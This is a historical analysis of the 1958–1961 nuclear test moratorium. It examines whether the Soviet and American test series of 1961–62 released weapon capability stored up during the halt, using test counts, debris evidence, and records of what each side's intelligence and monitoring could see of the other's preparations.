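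The Commission had promised that none of the experiments would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. The largest, in June 1961, released the equivalent of as much as four-tenths of a pound, and most released far less. Thorn and Westervelt suggest calling something a nuclear explosion only if fission releases at least as much energy, gram for gram, as high explosive does. By that standard the experiments were clearly not explosions, but Thorn and Westervelt proposed it 28 years later, and in 1958 nobody had defined what the moratorium forbade. The experiments used weapon parts, and in a few the chain reaction briefly sustained itself. Herbert Scoville, a well-known opponent of testing, later agreed that they were not bomb tests. The Soviet Union could not judge, because hardly anyone outside Los Alamos knew about the experiments until the 1970s.

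The experiments had limited but real technical value. They confirmed that the existing version of one weapon was unsafe, and the laboratory could switch to a safer version because it had happened to test that one fully before the halt. For another weapon, they showed what a safe design would look like but not whether it would work, so the design had to wait for tests. Much of the testing staff had moved to other work within a year of the halt. Assembling a new team for the experiments, and keeping it in practice, restored some of what Los Alamos needed in September 1961.

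### When the Soviet Union prepared

American officials suspected from the start that the Soviet Union would use the talks as cover. On the day the suspension began, Starbird warned that the Soviets would drag out the talks to keep the United States from testing. By the end of 1960 the Commission had largely convinced itself that the Soviet Union was testing in secret. Kennedy first reacted to the announcement of 30 August with anger at the Soviets for deceiving him and at himself for believing them. His aide Theodore Sorensen wrote that the tests had obviously been in preparation throughout the Geneva talks. But these were inferences from the size and speed of the Soviet series, 45 shots in 65 days by Ogle's count, and were not based on knowledge of Soviet plans.

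Andrei Sakharov, a leading Soviet weapon designer, recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev told the weapon scientists on 10 July 1961 that tests would resume that autumn. The leadership had therefore decided by then, 53 days before the first shot on 1 September, and may have decided earlier.

The largest bomb ever tested combined a stored casing with a design advance from 1958. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) describes its flight to the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya on 30 October 1961 under an aircraft that could barely contain it. According to *The possibility of bigger bangs* (2021), engineers built the huge casing in 1956 for a bomb of 20 to 30 megatons, and it stayed in storage after that project ended. In 1958 the designers found a way to make hydrogen bombs much more efficient, and in 1961 they realised that a 100-megaton weapon using the new method would fit the old casing.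 They tested it at about half that yield.

This was literally stored capability, but it is poor evidence of a secret plan to break the moratorium. The casing was left over from a cancelled project, and the design advance came before the moratorium, or at least in the year it began. The decision to combine them came in 1961. The announcement of 30 August already mentioned designs for bombs of up to 100 megatons, so this work was under way before testing resumed.

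Besides the bomb itself, the October shot involved a state commission, a team of designers at an airfield, and a second aircraft that served as a flying laboratory, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive. An American estimate gives a rough idea of how long such preparations took. In late September 1961, American planners estimated that they would need two and a half to three months for a short programme of air drops with instruments on the ground. If a Soviet organisation with working test sites needed about as long, it began in June, around the time when Khrushchev's decision must have been forming. A series as large as the Soviet one could have taken longer. Even so, the Soviets could have tested at that pace without preparing throughout the Geneva talks, as Kennedy's circle believed they had. The designs and devices could have accumulated in the ordinary course of work, as they did at Los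 Alamos.

### The American restart

In its announcement, the Soviet Union accused the United States of being about to test underground and waiting for a pretext. This was partly true. In the spring of 1961 the laboratories had drawn up lists of shots, and on 1 June the Commission allowed limited preparations in Nevada as long as few people knew. Officials charged some of the work to the programme for detecting underground explosions, which Bradbury called a "convenient umbrella". In early August Kennedy decided to order preparations for underground tests, but not to hold any until he had shown the world that he had done everything possible to get a treaty.

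But secrecy kept the work small. After reporters visited the Nevada site in July and wrote about the tunnels, Livermore's director argued that the publicity had removed the reason for caution. The Commission's new head of military work, General Austin Betts, replied that his instructions were still to do nothing the press might notice. At the end of August the laboratories did not have permission to drill new vertical holes or, in practice, to order the cable they needed. Betts thought they could fire perhaps four shots with useful measurements.

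On 31 August, the day after the announcement, he told them to fire something by 14 September and said that meeting that deadline mattered more than the data. Bradbury replied that his senior staff unanimously thought the procedure "appears insane". Kennedy still held back, and on 3 September he and Macmillan offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests. The Soviet Union fired two more shots in the next two days, and on 5 September Kennedy ordered a return to tests "in the laboratory and underground with no fall-out", a phrase Lombard (1961) quoted the following month in *Plowshare*.

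Los Alamos had a device that it could have fired on 10 or 11 September, but it was so small that foreign observers might not have detected it. Kennedy wanted a visible shot first, so Livermore went first with Antler, a 2.6-kiloton device fired in a Nevada tunnel on 15 September. Several minutes after the explosion, radioactive material began to pour out of the tunnel entrance, and Livermore lost nearly all its data. Planners had meant to use that tunnel complex for seven shots by the following June. Instead, crews had to clean it at about 100 feet a day, and each worker could spend only about three days inside before reaching the radiation limit. Los Alamos fired its own device on 16 September in a vertical hole filled with sand, which held back everything but a little gas. These were the first two shots of Operation Nougat, the American underground series.

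Two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, the United States had nominally resumed testing but had barely begun to learn about weapons from it. The leak also showed how little anyone had learned during the halt about containing an underground explosion, although the government had expected for more than two years that all future tests in Nevada would be underground.

Operation Dominic, the series of atmospheric tests in the Pacific, did not begin until 25 April 1962. Lost readiness explains only part of this delay. In late September 1961 the planners thought they could drop two bombs from aircraft within two weeks, and Burr and Montford describe Kennedy as delaying atmospheric tests until the spring. A full programme, however, needed a new task force to replace the one that had just closed, and a new base on Christmas Island because Eniwetok was no longer usable. The high-altitude shots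 went especially badly. One missile broke up a minute after launch in June 1962, and another burned on its pad in July and contaminated it with plutonium. A shot called Bluegill succeeded on the fourth attempt, in late October. The moratorium was hardly to blame for the faulty missiles, but it left the Americans less time to find the faults, since they had abandoned a high-altitude series planned for 1960.

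### Why only one side was ready

Because the Soviet Union chose when the moratorium would end, it could prepare for a known series of tests at known sites. American planners didn't know whether the halt would end next month or never, or what they would be allowed to test. Bradbury argued in 1961 that this uncertainty made detailed plans largely useless. He also saw no great hurry. A new weapon took four years to get from test to stockpile, he said, so "What do a few months matter?" This view was reasonable on military grounds, but it left out the political value of being able to respond quickly, which turned out to be what Kennedy wanted most.

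American openness widened the difference in the two countries' readiness to resume testing. American officials worked under scrutiny from the press and Congress, and they feared that visible preparations would suggest bad faith at the Geneva talks. The Soviet government could prepare in secret without that risk. Secrecy would have been less useful if it had dismantled its test organisation, as the United States did in the Pacific, but it evidently kept enough of the organisation to resume testing within months.

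The United States was nevertheless readier than its own officials had thought. In May 1961 Betts had estimated that a few simple underground shots would take one to three months to arrange, and a full series overseas 18 to 24 months. The actual times were about two weeks and less than eight months. The extra money and effort that a crisis brings explain part of the difference. Underground readiness may also have been better in late 1961 than it would have been a year or more earlier, as Ogle's epilogue says. It had fallen sharply after 1958, then recovered as the laboratories found related work for their test staff. A longer halt therefore does not always reduce readiness, if staff have useful work in the meantime.

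This recovery has been described as largely accidental. The United States later tried to plan for such a recovery. When it joined Britain and the Soviet Union in banning all but underground tests in 1963, the American military chiefs demanded a standing ability to resume the banned tests promptly. The Air Force equipped special aircraft, and the laboratories' staff took part in regular exercises. As a return to atmospheric testing seemed less likely, the money went to other programmes. In 1975 the Air Force withdrew its support, and President Ford removed the word "promptly" from the commitment.

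## Whether the tests of 1961 and 1962 released stored capability

The Soviet Union held 59 nuclear tests in the last four months of 1961 and 79 more in 1962. Its previous annual record was 34, in 1958. Whether this burst only made up for tests missed during the moratorium or went further depends on how many tests the country would have held if it had never stopped.

The Soviet counts below come from a Russian government list that Nuclear Weapon Archive reproduces. The American figures come from *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992* (Norris and Cochran 1994). For many tests the US government published only a range of yields, so *United States Nuclear Tests* uses an average for each range, such as 6 kilotons for anything under 20. The Soviet yields are totals for groups of years. They come from *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests* and from *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful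 Nuclear Explosions*, a compilation by NRDC, an American environmental group.

| Year | US tests | US yield (megatons) | Soviet tests | Soviet yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 18 | 0.2 | 6 | part of 2.4 (1953–55) |
| 1956 | 18 | 20.8 | 9 | part of 24.5 (1956–58) |
| 1957 | 32 | 0.3 | 16 | part of 24.5 (1956–58) |
| 1958 | 77 | 35.6 | 34 | part of 24.5 (1956–58) |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
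| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 0.1 | 59 | part of 220 (1961–62) |
| 1962 | 98 | 24.1 | 79 | part of 220 (1961–62) |
| 1963 | 47 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 47 | 1.1 | 9 | part of 38 (1964–90) |

### Tests missed and tests made up

One possible baseline is the average for 1953 to 1958. The Soviet Union held 80 tests in those six years, or 13.3 a year. At that rate it would have held 38 tests in the 34 months of the moratorium and 18 in the 16 months from September 1961 to December 1962, for a total of 56. It held none during the moratorium and 138 in the following 16 months. Its total passed the projected total before the end of 1961 and exceeded it by 82 tests at the end of 1962.

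The other baseline is the rate of 1958, when both countries hurried to test before the halt. At its 1958 rate of 34 tests a year, the Soviet Union would have held 142 tests over the same 50 months, only 4 more than it did. The same calculation for the United States gives a very different result.

| Country and baseline | Tests a year | Missed in 34 months | Expected in 50 months | Held | Running total, end of 1962 |
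|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1953–58 average | 13.3 | 38 | 56 | 138 | 82 above the line |
| Soviet Union, 1958 | 34 | 96 | 142 | 138 | 4 below |
| United States, 1953–58 average | 27 | 77 | 113 | 108 | 5 below |
| United States, 1958 | 77 | 218 | 321 | 108 | 213 below |

Depending on the baseline, the Soviet tests either overshot the trend or returned almost exactly to it. The American tests either returned almost exactly to the trend or hardly caught up at all, since 108 tests in 16 months is barely more than the 103 that the 1958 rate implies. A third baseline, the American average of 46 tests a year from 1963 to 1969, gives partial catch-up. At that rate, the United States would have missed 130 tests during the halt and made up 47 of them by the end of 1962. This one moratorium therefore shows all four paths a technology can take after a halt, depending on the country and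 the baseline.

Over the whole 50 months, including the halt, the Soviet Union averaged 33 tests a year and the United States 26. Without the halt, the Soviet Union would probably have held fewer than 33 a year, so it probably overshot. Before 1958 it had never held more than 16 in a year, and after 1962 it never held more than 31. The tests after 1962 were all underground, which made some of them harder and more expensive, so they are an imperfect guide. Testing was also growing quickly before the halt, so the six-year average is too low an estimate. But 34 a year looks like a pace the Soviet Union could reach before a deadline, and there is little sign that it was becoming normal.

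The result also depends on the end date. The Soviet Union stopped testing again in late December 1962 and did not resume until March 1964, so a calculation that ends in December 1962 measures the Soviet total at a peak relative to the line. By the end of 1964, the total was still 65 tests above the line on the lower baseline, but 63 below it on the higher one.

The answer for the Soviet Union is clearer when measured by total yield. At its 1953 to 1958 average of 4.5 megatons a year, it would have exploded about 19 megatons over the 50 months, but it exploded 220 megatons. Even if it had exploded all 24.5 megatons of 1956 to 1958 in 1958 alone, continuing at that rate would have produced only 102 megatons. The United States exploded 24 megatons, a third of what it would have exploded at its earlier average rate.

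Total yield reflects each country's choice of bombs to test more than its technical progress. The average Soviet test was almost five times as large as before the halt, while the average American test was about a third of its earlier size. Five Soviet shots accounted for 127 of the 220 megatons. Halving a warhead's weight while keeping its yield the same would be an important advance for a missile, but it would not show up in total yield.

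### The forecasts of 1958

In March 1958 a working group of the National Security Council, under the physicist Hans Bethe, told President Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, what each side would lose if testing stopped. The group said that staff at the weapons laboratories might do considerable work and build up a "backlog of ideas and untested developments" if they believed the halt was temporary, but that the weapons groups would deteriorate rapidly if staff believed it was permanent.

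The group also saw limits to what designers could do without tests. It thought they would probably need to test light thermonuclear warheads, which get much of their energy from fusion, at about a quarter of full yield. Heavy warheads were already close to the practical limit of yield for a given weight, at least in the United States. Most of the room for improvement was therefore in light weapons, where untested ideas were least reliable.

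Its forecast for continued testing is especially useful as a baseline. The Soviet Union was behind in nearly every weight class, so the group expected it to improve faster than the United States after 1958. The group also expected that, with unlimited testing, both countries would eventually reach similar results, differing only in when. A panel under James Fisk came to the same view during the halt, and *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 2* passed its report to the government in 1961. That July the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing, which advised President Kennedy, expected the two countries to approach the same general level fairly soon if both resumed testing.

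American experts had expected rapid Soviet progress from testing alone, so rapid progress in 1961 is not enough to show that the moratorium stored capability. The Soviet weapons of 1961 would show storage only if they were better than a few test series starting from the 1958 level could explain, and an overshoot only if they were better than uninterrupted testing would have produced by then.

The Central Intelligence Agency estimated how a moratorium starting in September 1958 would affect Soviet weapons. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (Lay, 1958) lists the agency's 16-page paper as an appendix to the Bethe report, but the government withheld all of it, along with two of the other four appendices. The main report describes its own figures for Soviet warheads at the end of 1958 as mere extrapolations from past progress. So even the full text would contain an American guess about how Soviet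 weapons would have developed without a halt, and no record of Soviet plans.

### What the debris showed

Bethe also led the Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group, which met in November and December 1961 and January 1962 to study measurements of the Soviet explosions and samples of their radioactive debris. Debris carries traces of the materials in a bomb and of how they reacted, so the group could compare the new devices with those of 1958.

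Twelve of the tests had yields between 1.5 and about 5 megatons. The published part of the group's January report relates nine of them to earlier designs:

| Relation to the 1958 devices | Tests | Yields (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent proof tests of 1958 devices | 3 | 1.6, 2.3, 2.7 |
| Very similar to a 1958 device | 1 | 4.7 |
| Modest but significant improvements | 2 | 1.5, 2.0 |
| Markedly different debris | 3 | 2.9, 4.6, 5.1 |

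A proof test checks that a design works as intended. The first four tests in the table belonged to a backlog, but they added little new capability because the Soviet Union had already exploded similar devices in 1958. They probably added confidence in the designs, but that gain may also have been modest, since Fisk's panel noted that most weapons in the American stockpile had never had a proof test and were straightforward extensions of tested designs.

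The other five are more likely to reflect progress that built up during the halt. The autumn series lasted about two months, which left little time to explode a device, analyse the results and design a new kind of weapon. Much of the work on the three unfamiliar devices must have come before the first shot in September. The debris can't show whether that work began in 1959 or in the summer of 1961.

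The smaller weapons show a similar mixture. More than half of the small devices from which the Americans collected debris showed signs of *boosting*, which uses a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient. The Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group saw this as a sign that Soviet interest in boosting had increased considerably. When the group re-examined the 1961 fission tests in October 1962, it found that most of the unboosted devices strongly resembled ones from 1957 and 1958 (Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group, 1962).

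Bethe's group concluded that the Soviet Union had a highly sophisticated weapons technology and that its weapons of a few megatons had become lighter. Government reviewers removed the weights before releasing the report, so the size of the reduction is not public. The group said of four tests below a megaton that the Soviets could probably have achieved part of the improvement with confidence without a full-scale test, but were unlikely to achieve all of it without more testing. If that is right, some progress in yield for weight can accumulate during a halt, but tests are needed to turn the rest into weapons that a government would trust.

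Time's *The Atom* reported that Kennedy's advisers had concluded that the Soviet Union was technically capable of making just about any warhead in the American arsenal. The January report was more cautious and said that the Soviets would need further tests to match American technology in light weapons. Time quoted Kennedy as responding to his advisers, "Just what did you gentlemen expect after all of the Soviet shots?" He attributed the gains to the tests, and the forecasts had also predicted that testing would produce them.

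Later reviews found smaller gains. In February 1963 the NSAM 205 Committee (1963), a government body that assessed the military importance of the Soviet tests, judged that advances from the 1962 tests below a megaton were not of major significance. That August it reached much the same judgment about boosted fission weapons. One would expect gains to shrink if designers were using up a store of ideas, but also if the weapons were nearing their practical limits, or if the Soviet Union already had warheads for most of its needs, as Bethe's working group had predicted it would by the end of 1958.

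### Why there were so many tests

Stored designs explain some of the burst in the autumn of 1961. But the United States also had stored designs. According to Time, its laboratories had developed some 30 weapons during the halt that had not yet been fully tested. Yet the country held only 10 tests in 1961 because it lacked the sites and crews for more. If each of the 30 weapons needed one full test, those tests would make up less than a third of the 108 American tests up to the end of 1962.

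The Berlin crisis better explains when the Soviet Union resumed testing. In *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7* (1961), American intelligence agencies judged that Western firmness over Berlin had almost certainly played a major role in the Soviet decision to resume at that time. They expected the Soviet Union to use the tests to frighten other governments, and correctly predicted that it would soon explode a very large bomb. Intimidation is a plausible reason for the largest tests but a poor one for testing a fission device of a few kilotons. It also explains little about 1962, when the Soviet Union held more tests than in 1961.

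According to the same estimate, the military need for tests had grown over time, and missile defence was probably the most urgent part of it. NRDC identifies five tests in 1961 and 1962 that were probably for missile defence, four of them in space. Bethe's group thought the many shots of 1.5 to 5 megatons might be connected with new missiles. In July 1961 the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing had already seen a strong incentive for the Soviet Union to test, especially if it wanted smaller and more mobile missiles.

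Engineers kept building missiles during the moratorium, and the list of warheads they needed grew longer. A longer list gives a government a reason to run many tests at once, but it doesn't make the designers more capable. A large number of tests could therefore reflect either unmet demand or stored capability.

Another explanation is a rush to test before an expected ban. Norris and Cochran attribute the 98 American tests of 1962, and 29 more in the first half of 1963, to the expectation that a treaty would soon end tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A deadline can increase testing even when no earlier halt has stored capability. American tests rose from 32 in 1957 to 77 in 1958, and Soviet tests from 16 to 34. This explanation is less certain for the Soviet tests of 1962, because Khrushchev kept rejecting a limited treaty until the late spring of 1963, as Burr and Montford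 report.

The timing of the two Soviet series limits what stored designs can explain. A burst of testing that drew on stored designs should slow as they run out, but in October 1962 the Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group found that the second series was running at a rate comparable to the first. Some devices in the second series may have been designed before 1961, but by 1962 the Soviet laboratories also had the results of the first series to work from. The tests had also changed in character. Only 2 of about 10 fission devices examined by then from the 1962 series showed boosting, so the laboratories weren't simply continuing the set of tests they had begun the year before.

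Stored designs probably made the first series larger and faster than it would otherwise have been. The Berlin crisis influenced when it began, and much of the laboratories' work came from the need for warheads. These explanations are compatible, and the published evidence is not enough to determine how many of the 138 tests each one explains.

### The 50-megaton bomb

The Soviet test of 30 October 1961 is weak evidence that progress was stored during the moratorium, even though it accounted for almost a quarter of the Soviet yield of 1961 and 1962.

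The bomb exploded 112 days after Khrushchev told his weapon scientists that testing would resume. If they designed it in that time, they used a casing from 1956 and a method they had found in 1958, both available when the moratorium began. In that case, the Soviet Union could have built much the same bomb in 1959 if it had wanted one and had been testing. The moratorium may then have delayed the bomb, but it would not have helped create it.

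Showing that the moratorium stored capability would require evidence that work in 1959 and 1960 made the bomb possible, or at least much quicker to build. Better calculations from those years, or experience with related designs, might have done so. But the size of the explosion isn't evidence of either, because a thermonuclear bomb can be made more powerful mainly by making it larger. NRDC notes that the Soviet Union never deployed the bomb.

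The bomb also weakens the evidence from the three unfamiliar devices detected in the debris. If Soviet designers could prepare a record-breaking weapon between July and October, they might have prepared other new designs in the same months. Those devices would then reflect rushed work that summer more than progress built up steadily over three years.

### Two countries and one halt

No country with a large test programme kept testing through the moratorium. Britain stopped along with the United States and the Soviet Union, and France was only beginning. No country can therefore serve as a comparison to show how many tests a major nuclear power would have held between 1958 and 1961 without the moratorium, or how much lighter its warheads would have become.

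Comparing the Soviet Union with the United States helps only a little in deciding whether the tests released stored capability. The Soviet Union chose the date of the restart, worked in secret, was further behind technically, and needed warheads for different missiles. Any of these differences could have made its burst of tests earlier or larger, and two countries are too few to separate the effects of four differences. Each country also decided when and what to test partly by watching the other, so they aren't independent cases.

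The halt of almost three years did not freeze weapon design, since both countries came out of it with untested devices. But those devices did not produce a burst by themselves, as the American experience in the autumn of 1961 shows. Estimating how much capability is stored in a year of halt would require the weights of the Soviet warheads and the dates their designers began work. The dates matter more, because they could separate what the Soviet laboratories accumulated from what they produced in a hurry once they knew that testing would resume.

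## What each side could see of the other's preparations

American intelligence could not tell when the Soviet Union had begun designing the devices it tested in 1961, because the United States had built its monitoring to detect explosions. Building a bomb or laying cable at a test range produces no pressure wave or fallout, so with good instruments Washington could learn of a test within hours but could not tell a week ahead that one was due.

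### The Geneva network

The experts who met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 agreed on four methods for catching a country that tested secretly after promising not to. Herbert Scoville, then a CIA official, described their work in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*.

| Method | What the instruments pick up | Capability the experts expected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic | Pressure waves in air or water | One kiloton in the air, up to a height of 30 km and perhaps 50 km | Meteors and volcanoes can give similar signals |
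| Debris | Radioactive particles in air or fallout | One kiloton, up to a height of 10 km | Samples take 2 to 20 days, and deep explosions release almost nothing |
| Seismic | Waves through the ground | 90% of disturbances as strong as a five-kiloton explosion | Earthquakes |
| Radio | A pulse caused by the explosion's gamma rays | Long range and accurate timing, for explosions on or above the ground | Lightning, at distances over 1,000 km |

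The seismic method determined the size of the network. An underground explosion first pushes the ground outward on all sides, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. Telling them apart requires clear records of the direction of the first movement from at least five well-placed stations. The Western delegation calculated that doing this worldwide for explosions down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations, while the Soviet delegation proposed 100. Both sides then settled for a limit of five kilotons, and the Soviet Union accepted the Western figure of 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. With the suggested 30 specialists at each post, the network would have needed about 5,000 specialists.

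Even with this network, 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would look just like five-kiloton explosions, according to the experts' estimate quoted that autumn in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* Inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. According to Scoville, they would look for recently used mine shafts or tunnels, excavations, supplies for a test, and instruments.

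These are all traces of preparation, so the experts knew that preparing a test left marks recognisable on the spot. But the inspectors would set out only after a suspicious tremor. A few months earlier, Bethe's working group had outlined a more intrusive system in the report that came with Killian's *Transmittal of Report* (1958). The report called for about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, occasional flights over both countries, and immediate access for mobile teams. Those teams, too, would go to places where a secret underground test was suspected to have already taken place.

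Nobody built the Geneva network, because the talks never produced the treaty it was meant to enforce. Fisk's panel estimated in March 1961 that the worldwide system would take six years to complete and, including satellites, would cost about $2 billion to install and $500 million a year to run. The panel expected the finished posts to detect atmospheric tests in the Soviet Union only about as well as the existing American system, partly because the best sites for seismographs were not the best for acoustic instruments. The American system had a 60 to 90% chance of detecting and identifying a five-kiloton explosion in the lower atmosphere.

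The Soviet Union broke the moratorium openly. It announced its test series in advance and exploded most of the bombs in the atmosphere, where even a perfect detection network could only have counted them.

### What American intelligence expected in 1961

Evidence of preparations had to come from ordinary intelligence sources, such as agents, intercepted signals and photographs. Their record was fair. Fisk's panel reported that over the previous twelve years these sources had alerted the detection system to the general place and time of test preparations. They had also picked up the ship movements and supplies that preceded Soviet underwater tests.

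The panel was less hopeful about spotting preparations by a country that was testing in breach of a treaty, since that country would try harder to hide them. It rated the American ability to see preparations for secret tests as "poor-to-good". It took some comfort in the fact that Soviet officials planning a secret test would not know how much the Americans could see, and would probably overestimate it.

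In June 1959 Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, gave senior officials an optimistic account of how intelligence could expose violations. Burr and Montford report that he thought the digging for an underground test would be relatively easy to spot. Photographs became harder to get less than a year later, when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 and Eisenhower stopped the flights over Soviet territory. An American reconnaissance satellite first returned film in August 1960. The early satellite cameras could show an airfield or a large building site, but not a bomb or a trailer full of instruments, and cloud often hid the ground.

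In January 1961, American intelligence agencies forecast what would happen if the United States resumed nuclear testing first, but they did not examine the case in which the Soviet Union went first. The State Department later published their estimate, NIE 4-61, as *Probable Short-Term Reactions to U.S. Resumption of Nuclear Tests* (1961). The agencies expected Moscow to hold off on open tests for a while, to make the most of condemning Washington, and then to follow. They noted that the Soviet Union had technical reasons to test and might even expect to gain if both sides resumed. The Joint Staff's intelligence director rejected the whole estimate, mainly because he thought it made too much of world opinion.

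In April the American delegation in Geneva reported that the Soviet negotiators had not changed their position at all since the talks reopened in March. Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, concluded that they meant to avoid an early agreement, according to an *Editorial Note* in the State Department's records. A government preparing to test might behave like this, but so might one waiting for its rival to test first.

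For the next few months, officials in Washington argued mostly about whether the Soviet Union was already testing in secret. The intelligence agencies issued an estimate on that question in late April. In July the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing, under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, said it did not know whether secret tests had taken place. Some activity looked suspicious, but other technical work could explain it equally well, and underground tests might have left no trace. On 3 August Dulles wrote that he had no important new information.

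Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, agreed that the evidence was insufficient. He concluded in *Letter From the Director of Defense Research and Engineering (Brown)* that it was therefore prudent to assume the Soviet Union might be testing. This is a reasonable precaution, but it treats a lack of evidence as grounds for suspicion. Soviet officials could have argued the same way about the United States, which had been secretly conducting its small hydronuclear experiments since January 1960.

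Kennedy's National Security Council discussed the panel's report on 8 August. Panofsky told the meeting that a party trying to conceal something can always succeed with enough effort, according to *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained about how little the United States knew of Soviet weapons. Dulles defended his agency's knowledge, and Kennedy asked for a report on the disagreement. A written order on 15 August gave the two sides two weeks to set out their positions if they could not agree. The Soviet announcement came 15 days after the order.

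Perhaps the most useful clue at that meeting was McCloy's account of a recent conversation with Khrushchev. McCloy reported that Khrushchev was under pressure from his military and had mentioned 100-megaton bombs as an economical way to use his large rockets. The minutes don't record anyone treating this as a sign that tests were near. The CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1961), a 72-page estimate of the whole Soviet programme, is dated 5 October, almost five weeks after the tests began.

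### How much warning there was

After the tests began, the intelligence agencies were much more confident about what had come before. *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), their 7 September estimate in the State Department's records, linked the resumption to Berlin. It also said that the Soviet Union had been preparing its test sites for many months in case it needed them, and had probably decided in late July to use them. If Sakharov remembered correctly, the leadership had already decided by 10 July.

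The estimate does not record how the agencies knew about those months of preparation. They may have seen the work at the time, and it may even have been the suspicious activity that Panofsky's panel could not interpret. Or they may have inferred it later from the size and speed of the series. If they did see it at the time, they lacked a way to interpret it, and more photographs might not have helped.

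The Soviet news agency TASS broadcast the announcement at 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that evening, the American government knew about it beforehand through intelligence channels and began drafting a reply, which the White House released at about 9 p.m. Officials' phone calls about the announcement all date from the same evening, so Washington probably had only hours of notice. The Soviet warning to aircraft two days earlier was a public hint, but a missile test could also have required such a warning.

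The first bomb exploded 32 hours after the broadcast, at 3 a.m. Washington time on 1 September, and this time the monitoring worked as intended. That day General Betts sent the laboratories a message, which the advocacy group ICAAD has put online. He reported that three acoustic stations had detected the explosion and that the best estimate of its location was near the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. By early afternoon no station had reported a seismic or radio signal. Betts did not expect proof that the explosion was nuclear before 4 September, since that usually required a sample of the debris.

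Earlier warning would have had limited value. If Washington had learned on 10 July what Khrushchev told his scientists, it would have had 53 days before the first Soviet shot. That would probably have been long enough to drill holes and order cable in Nevada, but not to rebuild the organisation that had run the Pacific tests. Kennedy would also have had to start preparing while he was still pursuing a treaty.

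### What Moscow could learn from the American debate

The Soviet government could follow much of the American debate in the newspapers. Panofsky's panel complained in July that press statements about resuming tests, though some were highly misleading, had given the Soviet Union a great deal of information about American programmes. Fisk's panel expected further leaks through espionage as new American weapons went into production.

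The Soviet announcement accused the United States of planning to resume tests soon to develop a "neutron bomb", a weapon that would kill mainly by radiation, according to the CIA's *Current Intelligence Weekly Summary* (1961) for 31 August. The National Security Council had discussed this weapon at some length on 8 August. The discussion suggested that the bomb itself would not need tests in the near future, although tests of related principles would help. Panofsky's panel thought that the first such device could not enter the stockpile before 1965. American officials were therefore interested in the weapon, but their plans were less definite than the Soviet statement claimed.

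Some American officials wanted to be even more open. A study from around mid-1961 proposed announcing that test preparations were under way but deciding later whether to test, according to notes on American files that ICAAD has also published. In *Memorandum from Dean to McCloy, August 18* (1961), the negotiator Arthur Dean suggested announcing each test shortly beforehand. He thought the news might leak anyway, and that the United States would lose support around the world if the Soviet Union revealed an American test first.

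Yet Moscow apparently did not forecast correctly from all this information. According to the September estimate, Soviet leaders probably expected in the spring of 1961 that the United States would soon resume testing, which would have let them test without taking the blame. By July or August they could see that Washington had not decided to resume. This was an American guess about Soviet thinking, but it is plausible given what politicians and newspapers were saying. Moscow could see much of the American argument and some of the preparations, but Kennedy had not yet decided whether to test.

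The American government did not announce every Soviet test it detected. In October 1961 Kennedy mentioned more than 20 Soviet atmospheric tests, although the Atomic Energy Commission had announced only 19. His press secretary explained that the government had withheld the others to protect its detection methods, according to *Russian A-Tests* (1961), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press. Fisk's panel had pointed out that such secrecy can make a rival more cautious. But it also makes accusations harder to prove in public, and accusations about preparations would be especially hard to prove because there would be no explosion to cite as evidence.

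### The demand to inspect preparations

On 7 February 1962 Kennedy said publicly that detecting explosions was no longer enough, and called for inspection and control to prevent a repetition of "prolonged secret preparations for a sudden series of major tests" (*The President's News Conference*, 1962). He feared that the Soviet Union might spend another year or 18 months preparing in secret and then hold a second series. He worried most about missile defence, where the results might shift the balance three or four years later. *Time* understood him to be demanding an inspection system for test preparations as well as monitors for the tests themselves.

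At the same press conference, Kennedy defended American preparations for atmospheric tests, which he had ordered without yet deciding to hold any. The American preparations were public and the Soviet ones had been secret. That difference is important, but an inspector would have found much the same equipment in both countries. Time also reported that Kennedy was in no hurry to announce his decision before the test facilities were ready, because an early announcement would expose the United States to protest for longer. Even a government that prepares openly may therefore have reasons to withhold its decision.

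A ban on preparations would have needed a definition of preparing, and it is hard to see what definition would have worked. Designers could keep working in their laboratories during the moratorium. A deep hole might be for a weapon test or for a research explosion to improve seismic detection. The United States was planning such research explosions under a programme called Vela, and in the spring of 1961 its officials charged some of their test preparations to detection research. A definition loose enough to allow legitimate work, including work that a test ban needed, would also have permitted much of what the Soviet Union did before September 1961.

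Inspecting preparations would also have been expensive. Under the Geneva network, inspectors would have gone only to places where instruments had recorded a signal. Preparations produce no such signal, so inspectors would have had to visit laboratories, factories and test ranges routinely, or rely on their own intelligence services to choose where to look.

The Soviet Union had resisted much less intrusive measures. At Geneva in 1958, its delegates refused for weeks to accept the use of aircraft to collect debris. Scoville attributed this to their fear of spying. They eventually agreed on the condition that each country would use its own aircraft over its own territory, with foreign observers on board. In the later talks, Burr and Montford write, the Soviet Union would usually accept about three inspections a year, while the United States at first wanted 20. Khrushchev explained in his memoirs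 that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

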